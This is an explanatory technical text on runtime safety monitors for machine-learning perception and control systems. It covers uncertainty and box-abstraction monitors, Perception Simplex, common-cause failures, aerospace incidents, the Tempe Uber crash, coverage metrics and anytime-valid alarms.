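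The most popular internal method is Monte Carlo dropout. Many networks use dropout during training, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but the monitor leaves it on and runs the same image through the network several times, with different neurons missing each time. If five runs put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.94, the answer hardly depends on which neurons are missing. If they give 0.99, 0.35, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.91, the average is 0.64 and the spread is wide, so the monitor should reject the answer. The drawback is the time this takes, since twenty consecutive 30-millisecond runs last 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 9 metres.

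Input monitors check the image before the network processes it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges. Engineers set a normal range for each property by measuring it in all the training images and excluding the most extreme values, for instance the outermost 1 percent. In flight, the monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its normal range. With a 1 percent cut on each property, it would also reject up to 4 percent of ordinary images.

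A check like this can catch fog or a failing camera but would miss an overturned truck in normal light. More elaborate input monitors use an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder has learned only from training images, a poor reconstruction suggests that the new image is unlike them. But the autoencoder may learn different features from the perception network, so one can handle an image well when the other does not.

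Dario and colleagues also built a monitor that reads activations, using a method known as box abstraction:

1. Run the training images through the network and record a list of values from a late layer for each correct detection.
2. Divide these lists into groups of similar ones.
3. For each group, store the smallest and largest value in every position. These limits define a box.
4. In flight, reject any detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

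Suppose each list has only two values. In one group, the first value ranges from 2 to 5 and the second from 0 to 3. A new detection with the values 4 and 7 lies outside this box, so the monitor rejects it unless another box contains it. The comparison is fast, and engineers can add it without retraining the network. Choosing the layer is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues found that different layers and methods work best on different data, and that there are no agreed guidelines for choosing among them.

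An output monitor can require a minimum softmax percentage or check whether successive answers are consistent. One consistency check looks for flickering. If the network detects a cyclist in two video frames, not in the third, and again in the fourth, it almost certainly missed the cyclist in the third, because real cyclists do not vanish for a fraction of a second. This check doesn't require knowing how the network works, but it can confirm the mistake only after the fourth frame, and it cannot detect a cyclist whom the network misses in every frame.

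Another group of external monitors compares the network's output with data from a different sensor. If the network labels an area as empty road but the lidar detects points a metre above the ground there, one of them is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues consider such comparisons very powerful for checking position and shape. The comparisons help little in telling a person from a statue.

Ferreira and colleagues report that published experiments conflict on which of these methods works best, and that one benchmark study got unsatisfactory results from several methods that had done well in their original papers. Rejecting an answer also does not supply a better one, so the car usually has to hand control to a human driver or brake hard. A less drastic option is to use a less specific answer. If the network cannot tell whether an object is a car or a truck, for example, the planner may need only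 "vehicle".

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many of these monitors come from research on out-of-distribution detection, which aims to recognise inputs that differ from the training data, on the reasoning that networks perform worse on such inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong goal. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and rejecting that image reduces availability without improving safety. The network may also misjudge a familiar image, and a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar inputs will miss the error.

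They propose judging a monitor by whether it catches wrong answers. For a network f, they define the model's scope as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. A perfect monitor accepts everything in D_f and rejects everything else. This set belongs to one particular network, so two networks trained on the same images can need different monitors.

"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38, with no obvious point at which the images stopped being familiar. If engineers counted the images as unfamiliar from the first step, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject four correct answers for every wrong one.

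To measure how much the difference matters, the researchers combined each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar data: three with new classes of object, three with changes such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 test cases. They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which images they had added. Even for new classes of object, where every answer on an unfamiliar image is wrong by definition, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share for changes such as blur and for adversarial attacks.

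These percentages depend on the mix of images. Suppose a network gets 6.3 percent of familiar images wrong, and a test contains 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images of new objects. The network makes 63 mistakes on the familiar images and 1,000 on the new objects. The perfect detector catches only the 1,000, which is 94 percent of the total. On a real road, new objects are much rarer. If the test had 63 images of new objects alongside the 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector would catch only half of the mistakes. The experiment may therefore understate the problem for a machine that spends most of its time in familiar surroundings.

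Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors by both standards and got different rankings. A box monitor was clearly the best at catching errors, for example, but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar data. A team that chose its monitor by the usual benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one.

The new standard also suggests a simple improvement, which is to leave out misclassified training images when building a box monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a single such image can stretch a box a long way. In the example above, one wrong detection with the values 4 and 8 would extend the box far enough to accept the 4 and 7 that the monitor should reject. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms. The gain is small but consistent across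 the test cases. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to set a monitor's threshold, adopts the same definition of a good monitor.

Unfamiliarity can still be a useful warning sign, because nobody knows the correct answer while the machine is running, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, still recommend testing monitors against every threat that the safety analysis identifies. Error-based tests also have a gap, since they cover only the mistakes that appear in the labelled test data.

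Dario and colleagues accept the criticism and use three monitors in sequence. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the conditions the system was designed for, such as a roll angle of at most 10 degrees. The second is the image-property check, and the third is the box monitor. Each covers cases that the others cannot. Blurring an image, for example, does not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the first monitor cannot detect it. The researchers also applied the first check to the 12,212 images in the training set before training. Only 64 percent met the system's stated operating conditions, so they removed the rest.

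*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a further check on whether the network's position estimate is based on the right kind of evidence. Researchers identify the meaningful internal features on which the estimate depends, which might include features that respond to runway markings. If those features are missing for a new image, the monitor discards the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. This addresses guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, which lists a system's internal representation of the situation, along with its inputs and outputs, as something to monitor.

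### A lidar detector with known limits

All these methods make a wrong answer less likely to get through, but none can guarantee that the car will detect the obstacle in front of it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, get such a guarantee for a less demanding task. They examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control and found that in each, the system had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it. In one, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

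To avoid a collision, the car needs to know which parts of the road are occupied, and it must not overestimate the distance to them. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake too early but does not cause it to hit the obstacle. The car does not need to classify anything, so a classical lidar algorithm can do this without learning. Bansal and colleagues used one called Depth Clustering, which compares the points where neighbouring laser beams land, working upwards from the lowest beam. On flat ground, the line from one point to the next is level. When a beam hits the back of a car, the line tilts upwards. If the tilt changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

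Because the beams spread out with distance, a small, distant object can fall between them. Bansal and colleagues calculated the smallest height that is certain to be detected at each distance and fitted a straight line that never falls below the results. An obstacle of height y at distance x is therefore certain to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With k = 0.03 and b = 0.12 metres, for instance, an obstacle 0.75 metres high is certain to be detected within 21 metres. The algorithm may detect it from further away, but the guarantee does not cover that.

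A guaranteed detection distance implies a safe maximum speed, because the stopping-distance calculation for the vehicle and the wall also works in reverse. If the car needs L seconds to process the measurement and then brakes at a, the highest speed at which it can always stop within a distance D is

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the researchers' simulation, the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, which they took to be 0.75 metres high. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.7 m/s, or about 64 kilometres per hour. At that speed the vehicle needs about 21 metres to stop, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The assumed delay was too short, since the slowest detection and checking times they measured add up to about 0.05 seconds. Using that delay lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s. Time spent waiting for the next lidar scan would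 lower it further.

Weather affects the speed limit more. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the original delay and a 10-centimetre safety margin, a range of 10 metres gives a limit of about 12 m/s, and a range of 1 metre gives 3.6 m/s, a slow cycling pace. The guarantee assumes that the car estimates visibility correctly and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, wide enough for a beam to hit, and not made of glass or another surface that reflects the laser poorly.

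While the car drives, the safety layer compares its own list of obstacles with the main controller's. If the main controller has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before it can stop, the safety layer applies the brakes. If the main controller has detected the obstacle, the safety layer leaves the decision to the main controller. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The safety layer releases the brakes once the main controller has detected the deer, even if the car then hits it, because swerving might cause a worse crash. The guarantee therefore covers missed obstacles but not a planner that detects an obstacle and drives into it.

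The researchers tested the algorithm on recordings from Waymo's cars in 16 clear-weather scenes. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were within the algorithm's stated limits. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected those too. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or out of place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle in two. The finding that the algorithm missed nothing therefore depends partly on the researchers' own judgement. The same vehicles also appear in many consecutive frames, so these detections are much weaker evidence than detections of 7,565 different obstacles would be.

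They also ran 2,400 simulations with different speeds, distances and configurations. Below the speed limit, a car whose main controller had missed the obstacle did as well as one that braked from the first moment. Above the limit, it crashed more often.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Perception Simplex's safety layer has no information about lanes. If the main controller misses a car parked close to the edge of the next lane, the safety layer may brake hard although nothing is in the way. Lane detection would prevent this, but it usually relies on a neural network. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), certification standards forbid a safety layer from using unverified learned information, because a mistake in the learned component could then disable the protection against that mistake.

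Synergistic Simplex relaxes the rule for some learned outputs and lets the safety layer and the main controller communicate in both directions. When the safety layer detects an obstacle, it sends the obstacle to the main controller and requests a new plan before braking. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer uses its own fallback action. The proof of safety is that every action the car takes either has passed a check that never approves an unsafe action or is the fallback, which is assumed to be safe.

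The safety layer receives the lane boundaries from the main controller's neural network. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further away. Bansal and colleagues decide which learned outputs the safety layer may use by drawing the software as a network of functions, with arrows showing which function depends on which. The layer may use an output if no chain of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector in either direction. They treat lane detection as meeting this condition.

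The safety layer cannot use a function that feeds the obstacle detector. If the same program cleans up the sensor data for both, a single fault could make both miss the same car, which the safety layer is meant to prevent. Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

The proof compares the probabilities that a fault leads to a wrong driving command. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault reaches the command directly, f₂ the probability that an obstacle-detection fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane-detection fault corrupts the safety layer.

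| What is faulty | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The new design preserves the guarantee of Perception Simplex, which covers only cases where obstacle detection alone fails. In those cases the lane information is correct, so passing it to the safety layer does no harm, and the probability stays at zero.

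The last row shows that Synergistic Simplex is more likely than Perception Simplex to issue a wrong command when both detectors fail. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability is 20 percent for Perception Simplex, 56 percent for Synergistic Simplex and 92 percent without a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design covered this case. They also compare lane detection to the brakes, which every monitor of this kind has to assume are working, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But if the lane boundaries were wrong, Perception Simplex would still brake for a missed car straight ahead, while Synergistic Simplex might place that car in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

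How much this matters depends on how often the two detectors fail together. They could do so even though no arrows connect them, because both may depend on the same earlier step. In the researchers' test system, both outputs come from a single network, TransFuser++, and the outputs of such a network normally share its early layers. Glare that corrupts what those layers compute could hide an obstacle and shift the detected lane boundaries in the same frame. A shared sensor could also make both detectors fail together.

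The experiments show a clear gain in convenience. In simulation, the researchers made the main controller overlook a stationary obstacle, either in the car's lane or in the next lane but close to the car's own, and ran each arrangement ten times.

| Arrangement | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
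| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The completed routes took about 15 seconds with either safety layer, compared with 10.5 without one. TransFuser++ cannot accept new constraints, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, where the car got past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs instead of being forced to stop. They never tested the two directions of communication together. They also assumed that the sensors worked and that lane detection was correct, so the results do not cover the case in which the new design is riskier.

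Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane boundaries, which could reduce that risk. The controller submits a camera image and the lane lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, 12 feet (3.7 metres) on an American motorway, then uses simple image processing to test whether the image shows markings there. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several lane-detection failures. A safety layer could use only certified lane lines and, when it had none, brake as Perception Simplex does. It would then not have to assume that lane detection is correct. But Jackson and colleagues have not yet verified the code for this check, and on roads without clear markings the car would again brake for obstacles in the next lane.

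## Independence, shared failures and how much safety a monitor adds

If glare hides an obstacle from both the main controller and its safety layer in the same frame, the safety layer is no help. This is a common-cause failure, in which two components fail together because they share a sensor, a design error, an assumption or a power supply. How much safety a monitor adds depends largely on how often such failures happen.

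### What engineers can separate

Independence is a matter of degree, and engineers can choose it part by part. The table uses the warehouse robot as the example.

| Separate part | Shared failure it prevents | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A frozen processor | The monitor runs on its own small computer |
| Power | A flat battery or a loose supply cable | The monitor has its own battery, and the brakes close without power |
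| Sensors | A wrong measurement | The monitor has its own speed sensor |
| Software | A bug in shared code | The monitor uses none of the controller's libraries |
| Specification | A wrong or missing requirement | A separate hazard analysis sets the speed limit |
| Design team | A shared misunderstanding | Engineers who did not work on the controller write the monitor |

Separation is harder to prove for items further down the table. For example, it is easier for an inspector to trace a power cable than to show that two teams did not misread the same sentence in the same way.

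Elektra, the Austrian railway signalling system that contains the original safety bag, first went into service in 1989. It is an interlocking, the equipment that prevents a signaller from setting conflicting routes for two trains. Its software has two channels with different designs. One works out the commands for signals and points. The safety bag, which Klein described in 1991, is the other channel, and it checks those commands against written safety rules. A prototype had between 100 and 200 rules. Elektra also triplicates its computers, so it keeps running when one breaks. But if both channels rely on the same track detector, both will have the wrong information when it misses a train.

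RoboX, a 115-kilogram robot that guided visitors round a Swiss exhibition in 2002, had two safety monitors running on separate hardware. *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*, by Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues, describes both. The first was a program on the navigation computer that watched the speed controller, the obstacle avoidance and the sensor drivers. If one of these failed, the program restarted it or stopped the robot. The second ran on its own small processor and checked that the first monitor was still sending a regular signal, that it acknowledged every bumper contact, and that the robot stayed below its maximum speed. If any check failed, the small processor stopped the robot by short-circuiting the motors and sounded an alarm.

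A monitor built into the control system has more data and can do more, while a separate one keeps working through faults that disable the control system. RoboX's built-in monitor could identify the failed task and restart it, so the tour could continue. Its separate monitor, a small processor, could only stop the robot. But if the navigation computer had frozen, the built-in monitor would have frozen too, and the small processor would have detected the missing signal. The small processor could not have detected a robot heading for a visitor at a permitted speed with all its programs running.

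Running a monitor on separate hardware also does not guarantee that its observations are independent of the controller's. Masson describes a robot monitor that could block commands and stop the robot but relied on the same observations as the controller, so it could share the controller's errors.

Up to eleven RoboX robots ran for a total of 13,313 hours over 159 days, and 4,086 failures stopped a robot until somebody intervened. About 79 percent of these failures came from the computer that handled speech and facial expressions, which did not drive the motors. Separating this software from the navigation software therefore contained most of the failures. The figures don't show how many dangerous failures the small processor caught, so they don't measure its coverage.

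### Why coverage depends on the controller

The danger that remains with a monitor in place is the product of two probabilities:

P(unhandled danger) = P(controller fails dangerously) × P(monitor misses it, given that failure)

Coverage is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor detects and handles in time, so the last factor is one minus the coverage. The condition "given that failure" matters because whatever made the controller fail may also affect the monitor.

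Suppose a controller has 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, and its monitor is out of order 0.1 percent of the time. If the two are independent and a working monitor catches everything, the rate of uncaught dangerous failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Now suppose that 5 percent of the controller's dangerous failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a shared power supply. The monitor then misses about 5.1 percent of dangerous failures, and the uncaught rate rises about 50 times, to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Building a more reliable monitor would hardly lower this rate, so the engineers would have to remove the shared cause.

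Coverage can also change when engineers change only the controller. If a controller has 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, it fails 100 times in a million hours. A monitor with 99 percent coverage misses one of these, so the rate of unhandled dangerous failures is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The engineers then retrain the controller, and its failures drop to 10 in a million hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. But the 90 failures they eliminated were all easy to detect, such as driving towards a large box in good light, and the monitor had caught them all. It still misses one of the 10 that remain, so coverage has fallen to 90 percent and the rate of unhandled dangerous failures is still 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

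Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that a monitor's coverage figure is valid only for the controller it was measured with. They therefore call it an illusory solution to test the monitor and controller separately and multiply the results. Engineers would like to do this because it appears to give the same assurance with a hundredth of the driving. Showing directly, with 95 percent confidence, that a system has at most one unhandled danger in a million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without one. Showing that the controller has at most 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour takes only about 30,000 hours without a failure, and showing that the monitor has 99 percent coverage takes about 300 simulated dangers, all handled.

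To test whether the problem occurs in practice, the researchers, from the University of Florence and City, University of London, trained a neural network to drive in a simulated town. They saved five versions as training progressed. A separate monitor, with no learned parts, used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked when it detected a risk of collision. Each version drove 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination, for a total of 2,400 trips.

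The researchers recorded every trip without the monitor and then replayed it with the monitor running. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation, leaving nothing to compare. The table shows how the results changed between the second and fifth versions of the network.

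| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the later version crashed less often than the earlier one on its own but more often than the earlier one with the monitor. With twice the vehicles, it had 26 percent fewer crashes alone and 18 percent more with the monitor. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the later version with its monitor, but the actual average was 0.174.

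The monitor still prevented more than half of the crashes in every case. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Their cars were far more dangerous than any real product, the five versions came from one course of training, and the monitor could not cause a crash in their set-up.

A coverage figure for an automatic controller with a fixed control law stays valid as long as the surroundings and the hardware do not change. If the controller keeps learning, engineers have to test it together with the monitor after each round of training. Recording coverage separately for each type of danger would also help. In the example with 100 failures, the monitor did as well with each type after the retraining as before, and only the mix of types had changed.

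### Three failures of redundant aerospace systems

In their NASA survey, Goodloe and Pike describe three incidents in which redundant equipment failed to contain a fault. They attribute all three to systematic design errors, which identical spare parts do little to protect against.

Before the launch of Space Shuttle mission STS-124 in 2008, a diode failed in a unit that passed sensor data to the four main computers. They compared their data and voted out any computer that disagreed with the others. Because the unit sent its data over a shared bus, the designers probably assumed that all four would always receive the same values. But a weak electrical signal can be so close to the threshold between 0 and 1 that one computer reads it as 1 and another as 0. One computer received bad data and was voted out, and three seconds later the same thing happened to another. A third dropped out when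 the faulty unit's built-in test equipment was queried. The voting had removed healthy computers and left the broken unit connected. Engineers stopped the launch sequence and replaced the unit.

Adding a monitor to the same bus would not necessarily have solved the problem. Goodloe and Pike argue that a monitor in a distributed system is just another process, with no overall view of the system. The added monitor would have received one of the conflicting versions, like every other computer.

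On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when its instruments warned that it was flying both too fast and too slowly. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet (12,500 metres), and its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt. Australian investigators traced the incident to an accelerometer that had failed in June 2001 but kept sending high values. The software had ignored those values and used the spare accelerometers. The maintenance computer had recorded the failure, but the software did not check that record when it started up, and the crew received no warning to have the unit replaced. When another accelerometer failed in 2005, a software bug made the system use data from the first one again.

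The two accelerometers failed four years apart, but they could do harm together without a common physical cause because the first failure was left unrepaired. Suppose such a sensor fails on average once in 100,000 flying hours. If mechanics replace a broken one after a ten-hour flight, the chance that a particular spare also fails during that flight is 1 in 10,000. If the aircraft flies for another 16,000 hours instead, the chance is about 15 percent. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that breaks silently, so engineers need to test monitors regularly and make any failure visible.

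In the third incident, a protective function caused the harm. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising towards Perth when one of its three air data units began to send data with false spikes. The false data indicated a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which is a sign of an approaching stall. In their normal mode, the A330's flight computers override the pilots if necessary to keep the aircraft within safe limits. They pushed the nose down, and the aircraft fell 650 feet (200 metres). Later they did so again, and it fell another 400 feet. Fourteen people needed hospital treatment.

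The captain had switched his display to another air data unit, but the flight computers apparently kept using the faulty one. The problem ended only when the crew selected a mode in which the computers no longer enforced the limits. Goodloe and Pike had only the investigation's preliminary findings, so their account of the cause is provisional.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and one human operator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official accident report, gives the following sequence of events.

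| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The driving system detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent, and its design leaves the response to the operator |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
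| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Three protections could have reduced the harm. Uber's own system could brake, but its design ruled out emergency braking when this could only make a crash less severe. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched off whenever Uber's system was in control. The only remaining protection was the operator, who according to the NTSB would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road.

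By a rough calculation, braking at the last moment might have slowed the car to about 20 mph before it reached the woman. This assumes that the car was travelling at 39 mph and was 1.2 seconds, or about 21 metres, away from her, and that the brakes took hold after 0.3 seconds and slowed it at 7 m/s². She would also have had a little longer to get out of the way.

The operator was in principle a highly independent monitor, because she used her own eyes and shared no software with the car. But people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A person's coverage can therefore fall as the controller improves, much as the monitor's did in the Florence and London experiment. Uber had also removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely checked how the remaining one behaved.

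The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced Uber's contributing failures, including poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, to an inadequate safety culture. The protections shared no technical fault, but Uber's decisions had weakened all of them. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's automatic braking available during tests, put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

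### Measuring what a monitor adds

Coverage alone is not enough to judge whether a monitor is worth having. Suppose a warehouse operator tests two monitors on the same 100,000 hours of recorded robot work. Without a monitor, the robots would have had 50 collisions. Each unnecessary stop interrupts work for six minutes.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gained (collisions prevented) | 45 | 48 |
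| Hazard remaining (collisions not prevented) | 5 | 2 |
| Coverage | 90% | 96% |
| Unnecessary stops | 200 | 5,000 |
| Availability lost to unnecessary stops | 20 hours | 500 hours |
| Share of stops that were necessary | 18% | 1% |

Monitor B leaves less than half as many collisions as Monitor A, but it causes 480 more hours of lost work and many stops, almost all of them unnecessary, which could tempt staff to switch it off. The choice between the monitors depends on how serious the collisions are, and this trade-off is not visible from coverage alone. Lost availability also includes work that the monitor never permits, which SMOF's permissiveness check is designed to reveal.

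Coverage measurements must account for detection delay. If a monitor detects every obstacle but detects half of them too late for braking to prevent a collision, its coverage is 50 percent. Testers should work out the last moment at which each intervention would still succeed and count only the detections before it.

A low false-alarm rate can still mean frequent false alarms, because a monitor makes so many checks. In the driving simulations, false alarms occurred in 0.4 to 1 percent of the time steps that needed no intervention. At ten steps per second, a rate of half a percent averages one false alarm every 20 seconds, although alarms may come in clusters.

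Goodloe and Pike propose four conditions for a monitor to benefit a system. Unless the system violates its specification, the monitor must not change what the system does or make it miss a deadline. The system must be at least as reliable with the monitor as without it. And adding the monitor should not require significant changes to the system's code, because such changes might force engineers to repeat the whole certification.

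The reliability condition allows a monitor to cause some harm, provided that it prevents more. If λ is the controller's rate of dangerous failures, C the coverage, and μ the rate at which the monitor itself causes danger, for instance by braking hard in front of a lorry, the total rate of danger is

λ(1 − C) + μ

The monitor makes the system safer only if λC is greater than μ. With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, C = 0.99 and μ = 10⁻⁶, the monitor cuts the total from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the controller later improves to λ = 10⁻⁶ and nothing else changes, the total is slightly higher with the monitor than without it, so the monitor is no longer useful unless engineers can reduce the harm it does.

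### Alarms with a limited false-alarm rate

A monitor that looks for gradual change has to tell a real trend from chance fluctuations. If it runs a statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate at every step, and the tests are independent, it will more likely than not raise at least one false alarm within 14 steps. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps the risk of a false alarm over a whole run below a chosen limit, however often the monitor checks.

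Their monitor checks a barrier certificate, a function B like the one Yang and colleagues used for a water tank, but for a machine affected by random disturbances. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most B's starting value, so a machine that starts at B = 0.02 has at most a 2 percent risk. But when a neural network has learned B from data, B may still rise on average, especially if the real machine behaves differently from the one in training.

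The monitor keeps a score M for the evidence against the certificate. The score starts at 1 and changes at each step:

new M = M × (1 + λδ)

Here δ is the latest change in B, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets before it observes that change. (This λ is unrelated to the failure rate above.) The score M behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that B will rise. If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. The chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by a result called Ville's inequality. For a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, the monitor raises the alarm when M reaches 20.

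Lowering the limit delays the alarm. If M grows by 20 percent at each step, it passes 20 after 17 steps. With a limit of 1 percent, M has to reach 100, which takes 26 steps. The limit applies to each run separately. To keep the risk at 5 percent over 100 runs, an engineer can allow each run 0.05 percent, but then M has to reach 2,000, which takes 42 steps.

Cao and colleagues also let the engineer change the threshold during a run. A patient monitor starts with a high threshold and lowers it, so that brief disturbances at the start do not trigger an alarm. An impatient one starts with a low threshold and raises it, which detects problems sooner but weakens the guarantee. With 400 steps and a nominal limit of 5 percent, the impatient version they tested had a guaranteed limit of 13.6 percent.

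They tested the method on a simulated robot arm controlled by a large pretrained neural network. They introduced faults in 180 runs, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. When the alarm sounded, the arm stopped and locked its brakes. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| No stop | 46% |
| Patient | 36% |
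| Constant threshold | 22% |
| Impatient | 11% |

The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs, even with the impatient threshold. The stops prevented little work here, because the faulty arm completed its task in only 12 of the 180 runs without them and in 10 with the impatient monitor. Some arms left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm. For dangers that fast, a machine also needs a direct rule about distance or speed.

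The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. An alarm also means only that the certificate is probably wrong, not that an accident is approaching. In one of the simulated systems, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of runs, yet the system never left its safe set, even when it was not stopped. These alarms were correct by the method's standard, but a warehouse manager would have counted them as unnecessary stops.

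### When the measurements are wrong

All of these calculations assume that the monitor's measurements are roughly correct. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, asks what happens if an adversary can control some of them. The system is a mobile phone network in which a monitor switches between a learned controller and a verified fallback. Some of the monitor's data comes from users' phones, which the network operator cannot trust.

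The monitor only has to determine whether the system is on the safe side of the boundary, not its full state. Al-Eryani proves that, for measurements without noise, the safety guarantee holds despite the corruption of any q measurement channels if and only if the channels left after removing any 2q are still enough to determine this. With noisy measurements, the condition is still necessary, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

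An example with speed sensors shows why the number is 2q. Suppose the warehouse robot's limit is 1.3 m/s, and one sensor reports 1.0 m/s and another 2.0 m/s. The monitor can detect that one of them is wrong but not which, so it must either risk a collision or stop a robot that may be safe. If there are three sensors and at most one is corrupt, at least two correct readings will agree, and the monitor can use their shared value. Here q is 1, and the one sensor left after removing any two is enough to determine the speed.

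Even when the measurements contain enough information to meet the condition, a monitor can fail to use it. The A330 had three air data units, and apparently only one was faulty. Three units measuring the same quantity are in principle enough to tolerate one that is wrong, but the flight computers still acted on the faulty unit's data.

Engineers can relax the condition if they know in advance which channels an adversary cannot reach. If those channels are enough to determine whether the system is safe, the monitor can still work when all the others are corrupt at once. For the warehouse robot, one trustworthy speed sensor wired directly to the monitor would be enough to enforce the speed limit, whatever data the controller sent.
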